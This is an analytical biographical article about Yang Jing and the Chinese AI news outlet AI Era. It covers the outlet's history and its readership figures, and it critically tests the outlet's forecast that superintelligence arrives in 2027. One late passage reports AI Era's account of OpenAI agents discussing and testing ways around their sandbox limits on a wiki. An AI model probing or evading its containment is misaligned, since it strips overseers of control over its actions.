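# Yang Jing, founder and chief executive of the Chinese AI outlet AI Era (新智元)

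## Yang Jing's career before AI Era, from biographical notes and interviews

Yang Jing (杨静) is the chief executive of AI Era (新智元, Xinzhiyuan), a Chinese news outlet covering artificial intelligence that Yang founded in September 2015. ChinaTalk's *The WeChat AI Field Guide* describes it as among the earliest and most successful Chinese media ventures to focus on AI.

Yang Jing is a common name, shared by an actress, several academics and the Asia bureau chief of The Information, an American technology publication. Even pages about the founder can be mislabelled. For example, the web portal NetEase (网易) carried AI Era's own anniversary report, *新智元11周年官网上线！AI帮CEO杨静找回了金宝街奶奶家* (2026), with a keyword tag for the actress.

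AI Era grew on WeChat, Tencent's messaging and social app, which most people in China use. Anyone can open a WeChat official account and publish articles straight to subscribers' feeds, where readers can share them. Government bodies, state media, independent journalists and companies all use official accounts, which ChinaTalk compares to the newsletter platform Substack. Because Tencent supplied the distribution, a small team could reach readers without building a website or an app.

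In August 2014, China's internet regulator issued rules that reserved political news for accounts run by news organisations and other licensed publishers. Everyone else needed approval before posting or reposting it. The restriction largely did not apply to accounts that covered only machine-learning research and technology companies.

AI Era's coverage often refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. How far AI must exceed people to count as ASI matters because AI Era expects it to reach that threshold in 2027. In *从通用人工智能到超级人工智能还有多远*, a commentary for the business outlet Yicai, Yang Yanqing (杨燕青, 2026) puts AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The commentary defines ASI as a system that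 reliably outperforms an organisation of tens of thousands of leading experts in almost every field of thought.

AI Era's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), an article on a Google DeepMind report, uses a similar standard, setting the ASI threshold at what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years. It also describes how ASI could arrive through more computing power alone, without any single model having to become smarter than a person. In this scenario, a thousand copies of a human-level AI, multiplying tenfold each year, would number a hundred million after five years. If those copies shared their knowledge and thought a hundred times faster than people, they would together amount to a superintelligence.

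The traceable record of Yang's career before September 2015 consists of one post. According to ChinaTalk, Yang was a researcher at the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI), China's national learned society for AI, when AI Era began. ChinaTalk's contributors wrote this about ten years later and cite no source. They do not say when Yang started, what the work involved, or whether Yang kept the post after founding the outlet.

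The word "researcher" is also ambiguous. It may translate 研究员 (yanjiuyuan), which is a senior rank equivalent to professor in a state research institute, but other organisations give the title more loosely to analysts and policy staff. A learned society is mainly a membership body that runs conferences and publications, so the title alone is poor evidence that Yang did laboratory science rather than writing about the field or helping to organise it.

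It is probably too strong to say that Yang worked for a branch of government, although ChinaTalk describes the CAAI as affiliated with the Ministry of Civil Affairs. The ministry registers national societies of every kind in China, and registration does not make a society part of the ministry. The CAAI's scientific ties are to other bodies. The China Association for Science and Technology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave official guidance for its 2016 congress in Beijing, according to Huodongjia, an events site.

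That congress gives some idea of who the society dealt with. Nearly forty scientists and industry figures spoke over two days to about a thousand people from several hundred companies and academic institutions. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tsinghua University all sent people. The CAAI's chairman at the time was Li Deyi, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and the society had already held a congress in 2015, the year AI Era began. A post at the society could have given a future editor unusually good contacts. Whether it did so for Yang is a guess, because no source connects Yang with either congress.

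These accounts contain nothing about Yang's education or any earlier work in journalism, internet companies or online communities. A conference speaker's or author's biographical note might fill some of the gaps. But people usually write such notes about themselves, so the notes are better evidence of how they want to present their careers than of dates and job titles, which need a second source.

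Yang's reasons for choosing AI are just as hard to establish. In the 2026 anniversary report published on NetEase, AI Era's writers compare the founding to lighting a candle for AI, which the outlet had made its only subject. By their account, the outlet was committed to AI from the start, but they were writing eleven years later and do not explain what drew Yang to the field.

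## The founding and growth of AI Era, from outside accounts and company figures

AI Era dates its founding to 7 September 2015. The date appears in *刚刚，新智元网站诞生！* (2026), the article announcing its website, and in the anniversary report on NetEase from the same evening. ChinaTalk gives the year as 2015. AI Era does not say whether this was the day it published its first article, opened its WeChat account or registered a company.

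The available sources give few details of AI Era's early history. ChinaTalk names Yang as the founder and mentions no partners, and neither ChinaTalk nor AI Era's two anniversary articles name an investor or give the size of the staff. It is also unclear what the outlet first published. In its announcement, AI Era acknowledges that its old "breaking" and "blockbuster" items dropped out of view over time on WeChat, and describes the website as the first place where readers can search for them.

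AI Era launched at a good time, six months before Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016. ITBear's *新智元十一周年* (2026), an unsigned summary of the anniversary on a Chinese technology news site, lists three milestones since the launch: the match, the invention of the Transformer (the neural network design behind today's language models), and the arrival of ChatGPT.

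### Conferences and income

Within about two years AI Era was running large events. The best documented is AI World 2017, which it hosted at the China National Convention Center in Beijing on 8 November 2017. China Daily's *Zhongguancun companies listed on the AI Oscar of AI World 2017* (2017) put attendance at more than 2,000. That is about twice the audience at the CAAI's congress in August 2016, which Huodongjia called the largest AI event in China that year. Organisers usually supply such numbers, and neither publication says who counted.

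At the event, AI Era also gave out prizes that China Daily calls the AI Oscar Awards. The categories included the top ten people, "stars", "rising stars", venture capital firms and innovations. The winners included Baidu, the voice-recognition company iFlytek, the chip designer Cambricon, the facial-recognition company SenseTime and the news app Toutiao.

China Daily calls these the most revered AI awards in China, which is hard to believe when the outlet giving them was barely two years old. The article ran on the newspaper's regional site under a headline about companies from one Beijing science park, and it reads more like publicity for the park than an assessment of the awards. The prizes also gave AI Era a conflict of interest, because it was honouring companies that an AI news outlet would normally cover. China Daily does not say who chose the winners or whether any of them sponsored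 the event.

At the ceremony Yang launched an AI Era mini program, a small app that runs inside WeChat. Tencent had opened WeChat to mini programs only that January. Experts whose identity AI Era had verified could post ideas in the program, and ordinary users could read, like, comment on and share them. More than a hundred experts had joined by the launch.

Yang said the program would help people find technical knowledge and talent directly and bring together companies from different parts of the AI supply chain, and hoped it would also connect AI companies with traditional industries. This meant AI Era would act as a broker as well as a publisher. China Daily wrote about the program only at its launch, so the article doesn't show whether any company found a partner or an employee through it.

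These activities are the best clue to how AI Era earned money. Trade publishers commonly sell tickets, sponsorship, advertising and paid articles, but neither China Daily nor ChinaTalk reports which of these AI Era sold, or what its revenue was. ITBear reports that in 2026 the outlet was also offering data access to industrial partners, but does not mention a price.

The market around AI Era was growing quickly. At AI World 2017, Speech Valley of China, an industrial base for AI companies, released an index of the country's AI industry. The index had risen 44.23% in a year and was twice its 2015 level, which implies a rise of about 39% in 2016. China Daily does not explain how Speech Valley calculated the index. If it was roughly right, a specialist outlet could have gained readers and sponsors without taking any from its rivals.

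### The 2016 "World AI Conference"

AI World 2017 was probably not AI Era's first conference. ChinaTalk says AI Era hosted the first World AI Conference (WAIC) in 2016, but gives no exact date, venue or attendance.

The abbreviation is misleading because WAIC normally means the government-backed conference in Shanghai, where Xi Jinping spoke at the opening in July 2026. A Xinhua article in 中国信息报 (2026), a newspaper run by China's National Bureau of Statistics, traces that conference to 2018. A collection of speeches, *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*, gives the dates as 17 to 19 September 2018. Jack Ma, then chairman of Alibaba, began his speech there by greeting Li Qiang, then Shanghai's Communist Party secretary.

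Xinhua's wording could mean that the conference was first held in 2018, or only that it was first held in Shanghai that year, after earlier editions elsewhere. The second reading is unlikely, because AI Era was running AI World in Beijing less than a year before the Shanghai conference opened, and China Daily treats AI World as the outlet's own event.

The most likely explanation is that AI Era held a private conference in 2016 whose Chinese name also translates as "World AI Conference", and that ChinaTalk's contributors gave it the initials of the better-known Shanghai conference. If so, AI Era held a world AI conference before Shanghai did but did not start the Shanghai series.

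Claims to be first were common at the time. The government-hosted World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin billed itself in June 2017 as China's first international AI convention, although AI Era had apparently held its own conference the year before. In August 2016 the technology outlet Leiphone hosted a meeting in Shenzhen on AI and robots, with the China Computer Federation as its sponsor. On its *Global AI and Robotics Conference* page, Leiphone called it the most influential conference in the field in China. AI Era and Leiphone, both media companies, were therefore among several organisers competing for the same speakers and sponsors.

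### Readership

According to ITBear's summary, AI Era has a 41.2% share of "mainstream reading" (行业主流阅读份额), which ITBear says puts the outlet in a leading position among specialist AI media. The summary also reports that one AI Era article in 2023 drew 5.5 million reads.

ITBear gives its source only as "the internet". Its summary appeared less than six hours after AI Era's anniversary report and covers much of the same material in the same order, including Yang's speech. Both figures therefore probably came from AI Era, so the summary does not independently confirm them.

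The 41.2% is hard to interpret because ITBear does not say which outlets AI Era was compared with, over what period, or on which platforms. For example, if AI Era had 41.2 million of the 100 million reads across one group of accounts, adding general technology outlets with another 100 million reads on AI topics would lower its share to 20.6%. "Mainstream" may also mean that the count left out smaller accounts, which would raise the share.

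The figure of 5.5 million reads is more concrete, but outsiders would struggle to check it. WeChat shows the public exact counts only up to 100,000 reads and "100,000+" above that, though account owners can see the full number. AI Era also publishes on NetEase, and ITBear does not specify whether the total comes from WeChat alone or from several platforms.

Even if the number is right, it describes one unusually successful article, and a typical one could have had a much smaller audience. The count also doesn't measure how many people finished the article, believed it or learned from it.

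No comparable figures are available for AI Era's two closest rivals, Synced (机器之心) and QbitAI (量子位), so it is unclear which of the three is largest. ChinaTalk compares them by content. Synced, which also began in 2015, follows machine-learning research much more closely than general technology publications do, and keeps its own directory of AI models. QbitAI is fairly accessible and covers popular trends, and ChinaTalk says it also reaches many people in China's AI community.

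### Assessments of the journalism

A ChinaTalk guide places AI Era first among its favourite accounts for headlines. It describes the feed as a mix of repackaged stories from Western technology media, accessible explanations of new research, and articles for enthusiasts. ChinaTalk says AI Era does little original reporting, but still recommends it as a single place to keep up with AI in China. The guide collects recommendations from readers of these accounts, so it is informed opinion rather than a systematic comparison.

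ChinaTalk describes AI Era as one of the most successful ventures of its kind, but does not define success or give figures for profit, revenue or readers. AI Era's survival for a decade and its prominence among readers would support the description, but would not show that the business was especially profitable.

The two articles that ChinaTalk suggests reading first fit its description of AI Era's feed. One explains the *Nature* paper on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. In the other, AI Era's staff try out GPT-5-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, which is first-hand work but not reporting in the usual sense. ChinaTalk praises the original reporting of 36Kr, a business outlet, and GeekPark, a technology outlet, so not all Chinese technology media share AI Era's lack of it.

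Repackaging foreign stories can also change them. ChinaTalk reports that 36Kr ran an abridged translation of its article about AI companions, leaving out a comparison of American and Chinese regulation and the section linking the Chinese government's interest in AI boyfriends to falling birth rates. The author, Zilan Qian, guessed that the translator made the cuts partly for political sensitivity and partly for length. ChinaTalk does not accuse AI Era of anything similar, but readers who rely on AI Era's versions of foreign stories face the same risk.

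ChinaTalk does not discuss AI Era's accuracy, but AI Era's own articles contain some warning signs. In the website announcement, AI Era reports that OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 days for every working day of a human researcher. By the middle of the article, it describes an "alien civilisation" improving itself at 3.1 times speed. The ratio does not measure how fast AI is improving, because agents can run for three days and achieve very little.

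AI Era's anniversary report makes a plainer mistake when it says that a bound on gaps between prime numbers had not moved for eighty years before an AI-assisted advance lowered it from 246 to 186. A bound of 246 means that mathematicians have proved there are infinitely many pairs of primes no more than 246 apart. They had no finite bound at all until Yitang Zhang proved one in 2013, and the Polymath project, an online collaboration, reached 246 in 2014. AI Era may have confused this result with a different one.

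AI Era's two articles also report different test scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The website announcement gives 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with its own memory system. The anniversary report gives only a score of 99% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar tasks, and doesn't mention the conditions. The announcement doesn't name its test, so the scores may come from different tests. If they come from the same one, the anniversary report left out the much lower score under standard conditions.

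Both articles promoted AI Era's own anniversary, and its other coverage may be more sober. Its article on the Google DeepMind report, for example, set out the arithmetic of multiplying AI copies clearly enough for a reader to check. Two articles are too few to show how often the outlet makes mistakes. ChinaTalk reports that official accounts often restrict comments, so readers who notice a mistake may have trouble pointing it out. It recommends other sites for discussion, such as the question-and-answer site Zhihu.

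AI Era presents its standards differently, promising in the website announcement that its algorithm for choosing news will no longer follow traffic alone, and will track how stories develop and check what the people involved said. The announcement describes a new product and isn't a reply to ChinaTalk, but it addresses the weaknesses of a feed built on other people's reporting. The same website has a top-ten list of AI Era's articles, ranked by reads over the past thirty days.

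## Yang Jing's roles and forecasts since the founding, from speeches and the outlet's reports

Yang was still running AI Era in September 2026, when the outlet's anniversary report named Yang as founder and chief executive. People who run trade publications often also sit on committees, advisory boards and judging panels. There is little reason to list such posts in a report on a company's anniversary, so the report is weak evidence that Yang has none.

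### The eleventh anniversary and the website

AI Era celebrated its eleventh anniversary on the evening of 7 September 2026 at the Regent hotel on Jinbao Street in Beijing. Yang spoke in front of a large screen showing a clock. The themes of the speech were the countdown, the final battle, going home and a new world. AI Era's report on the anniversary mostly paraphrases the speech, so it is better evidence of Yang's topics and the company's position than of Yang's wording.

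"Going home" referred to tracing the neighbourhood's past with AI, and "a new world" referred to the new website. The "final battle" had four fronts. ITBear's summary of the event covers the race between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, China's standing in AI, and a contest among media outlets to interpret ASI for the public, but it does not number the fronts.

According to ITBear, China accounts for 70% of the world's generative AI patent applications, and people of Chinese descent (华人) make up half of the top AI talent. The number of applications is a poor guide to quality, and 华人 includes researchers who live and work outside China, such as in California.

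AI Era divides its website, aiera.com.cn, into four layers by timescale. The timescale of the first, "ASI Spacetime", is seconds, though only its news feed could update that fast. AI agents search for news around the clock to fill the feed, which covers the past 72 hours. The layer also has a selection of the last day's main events, which the site rebuilds every hour, and a daily set of graphics.

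According to the website announcement, the first layer will have no delay. This is hard to reconcile with AI Era's promise to check what the people involved said, because nobody can check a story the instant a machine picks it up.

The second layer, "ASI Revelation", covers a timescale of days and contains AI Era's longer analysis and videos. "ASI Coordinates" comes next and covers weeks, while "ASI New World" covers years.

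### The singularity proximity index

The site also introduced AI Era's singularity proximity index (奇点临近指数), a composite score of AI progress. ITBear reports that it combines more than ten independent data sources and 29 second-level indicators. "Second-level" suggests that AI Era groups the indicators under broader headings. ITBear does not report how any headings or indicators are weighted, or what any score means.

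The weights matter a great deal. Suppose an index had two parts, and a model scored 90 on coding and 20 on research judgement. The same model would get an index of 55 with equal weights, 76 if coding counted for 80% of the total, and 34 if judgement did.

Tests also stop measuring progress once models score near the maximum. According to the anniversary report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, so an index that included this test could gain almost nothing more from it, however fast AI improved. If AI Era then replaced it with a harder test, the index could fall even as the models improved.

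A reader who didn't know the method behind the index could at most tell whether it was rising or falling, and only if AI Era kept the method constant. The score would not give the probability of a singularity or the time left before one. It would also be weak support for AI Era's forecast, because the company both chooses the indicators and makes the forecast.

### The forecast for 2027

At its tenth-anniversary summit on 7 September 2025, AI Era predicted that AI would reach the critical point (临界点) for ASI in 2027. A year later, it said that AI had not necessarily reached ASI, but that the singularity had arrived and the sprint towards ASI had begun. The wording of the 2025 forecast comes from the 2026 anniversary report, which credits it to AI Era rather than to Yang personally.

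Announcing the singularity was less eccentric in September 2026 than it would have been a year earlier. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that leading AI developers were using the word themselves. Axios defined it as the moment when machines begin to speed up their own evolution, a much lower threshold than superintelligence.

"Critical point" is more ambiguous. It could mean the moment AI becomes superintelligent, or the moment progress towards superintelligence becomes self-sustaining. The second could happen years before the first, and people could disagree about whether it had happened, so a forecast that fits both readings is hard to prove wrong.

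The date is also imprecise. The clock behind Yang counted down to the start of 2027, with 117 days left, but AI Era's supporting arguments extend to the end of that year. At the rate of progress AI Era assumes, the length of task that AI can manage would grow eightfold in those twelve months.

AI Era bases the forecast on three trends: agents are completing longer and longer tasks on their own, new frontier models appear every month, and AI has begun to do AI research.

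### Testing the first trend

The first trend comes from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

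AI Era describes an agent's horizon as how long it works on its own, but the horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans. An agent with a 12-hour horizon might finish in one hour a task that takes a human 12 hours.

The rate has good support. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the pace might have increased since 2024. AI Era cites newer METR data for a doubling time of three to five months and uses four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

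The anniversary falls almost 16 months before the end of 2027, which is enough time for four doublings, or a 16-fold increase. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary from April, puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That is a cautious starting point for September, because METR has since published newer results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

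Sixteen times 12 hours is 192 hours, or nearly five working weeks of 40 hours. AI Era claimed that AI would be able to complete a project of several weeks by the end of 2027, so the sum works. It also survives a slightly slower rate, though not the old one:

| Doubling time | Growth over 16 months | Horizon at the end of 2027 | Working weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40 times | 484 hours | 12.1 |
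| 4 months | 16 times | 192 hours | 4.8 |
| 5 months | 9.2 times | 110 hours | 2.8 |
| 7 months | 4.9 times | 59 hours | 1.5 |

The starting figure is less certain than the doubling rate. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling, the result would then be between two and eleven weeks, which still roughly fits AI Era's claim.

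But a 50% horizon means that an agent can be expected to finish only about half of the projects of this length. AI Era's statement that AI "can" complete such a project leaves this out.

A bigger difficulty is that benchmark tasks are tidier than most work. OpenAI reported in "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026) that in October its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours on OpenAI's own research. If that horizon doubled every four months from October, it would reach about 34 hours by the end of 2027, less than one working week.

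Even that may be generous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside the labs, using the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. The extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's measured figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated. AI Era's claim is therefore plausible for benchmark tasks but doubtful for everyday research.

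### Counting new models

AI Era says frontier models used to appear every three to six months and now appear monthly, so it predicts another 15 generations by the end of 2027. Its examples are Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, which came out within a few days of each other in September 2026.

Those models came from three companies. If three companies each release a model every three months, the industry averages one a month, but each company goes through at most four generations a year. According to Anthropic's announcements, Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, so the gaps were about twelve and ten weeks. At that pace, the Fable line would gain about six new versions, not 15, in 16 months.

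A release date also doesn't show how much better a model is. In ITBear's summary, Gemini 3.8 Flash is notable for its low price and GPT-6 Astra for its large gains on benchmarks. Counting each as one generation gives a low price the same weight as a large gain in ability.

### AI research by AI

The third trend is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. It matters most for the forecast because it could speed up the other two trends.

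AI Era introduces the trend with weak evidence. It cites OpenAI president Greg Brockman's announcement that the AGI era had begun, which concerns how capable AI is, not who does the research. The anniversary report includes a more relevant example elsewhere, describing GPT-6 Astra as the first model whose predecessor supervised its training.

Much stronger evidence came out two months after the event. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's investigation into how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

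Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, the assessment supports AI Era's third trend better than anything in the anniversary report does.

### Whether the trends lead to superintelligence

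The three trends are closely connected, although AI Era presents them as separately converging on the same year. Better agents help researchers build new models sooner, and those models then handle longer tasks. The trends' agreement on the year is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements.

If the trend in task length merely continues, it also won't reach the low end of the ASI threshold in AI Era's coverage until about September 2034. That threshold is the work of ten thousand experts over ten years, or 200 million hours if each works 2,000 hours a year. Getting there from 12 hours takes about 24 doublings, or eight years at four months per doubling.

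Reaching the same point by the end of 2027 would require the doubling time to shrink by a quarter with each doubling, from four months to three, then to two and a quarter, and so on. The times add up to 16 months, but the last doubling would take about four hours. METR did not design its scale for tasks this large, and many AI copies working together might cross the threshold even if no single copy could complete such a task. The calculation still shows how much the forecast depends on acceleration.

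Some forecasters think acceleration on that scale is possible. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR's assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as finding neither a bottleneck nor strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further.

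Lifland and colleagues, whose group wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, now all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. AI Era chose 2027 more than a year earlier, so its timing looks better now than it probably did in 2025. But a superhuman AI researcher is a lower bar than ASI and has a much clearer definition than AI Era's "critical point".

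METR's tests also give a reason to doubt that the gains will spread evenly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by checking its answers automatically, but they can't check this way whether a research direction is worth pursuing. If AI speeds up only the parts of research that are easy to check, the need for human judgement could limit how fast research advances.

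Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* discusses further obstacles. According to wallstreetcn's Chinese summary, *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, these include shortages of data, chips and energy, the growing difficulty of research, and deliberate slowdowns through regulation. The report also raises the possibility that today's AI recombines human concepts well but cannot discover new ones. Testing new concepts may require physical experiments, which take time however fast an AI thinks.

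AI Era told readers about these six obstacles in its June 2026 article on the DeepMind report, calling them "walls of sighs". The anniversary report, published three months later, didn't mention them in its case for 2027. The three trends support a forecast of faster progress in 2027, but to support a forecast of ASI, AI Era would also have to explain why none of the six obstacles will prevent it.

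### AI risk and governance

Yang's views on AI risk are much less clear than AI Era's forecast. The anniversary report has several paragraphs about danger but does not attribute them to Yang. Most concern *An Alien Mind* (《一个异星心智》), an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published that day. In AI Era's paraphrase, Pachocki warns that people do not understand the systems they are building and that monitoring them is becoming less reliable, and calls for caution. AI Era adds that he admitted this with a slight shudder, although it is describing a written essay.

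AI Era is more reliable on OpenAI's other post from the same day. It reports that OpenAI had put an "automated AI research intern" to work and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says the same in "Research acceleration" (September 2026). AI Era also reports that the top tenth of researchers were each using more than $7,000 of AI a day. The figure for the median researcher was $2,400, according to OpenAI's November post.

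The anniversary report stretches its comparison with *AI 2027* further by declaring that the scenario's plot is now coming true. According to the report, OpenAI's agents turned DSEWiki, a German programmers' wiki, into a message board, where they discussed and tested ways around the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. In the scenario, though, the AI can break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. AI Era does not report that the agents on the wiki did any of these things.

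On governance, AI Era compares the industry to a driver with one foot on the accelerator and the other on the brake, but it proposes no rule or policy in that passage. ITBear's summary ends with a wish for the "healthy development" of AI, a stock phrase in Chinese policy writing, but does not attribute the wish to Yang.

The event produced one practical offer, an invitation to university students to help evaluate models. If AI Era publishes the students' results and methods, readers can compare the results with its index.
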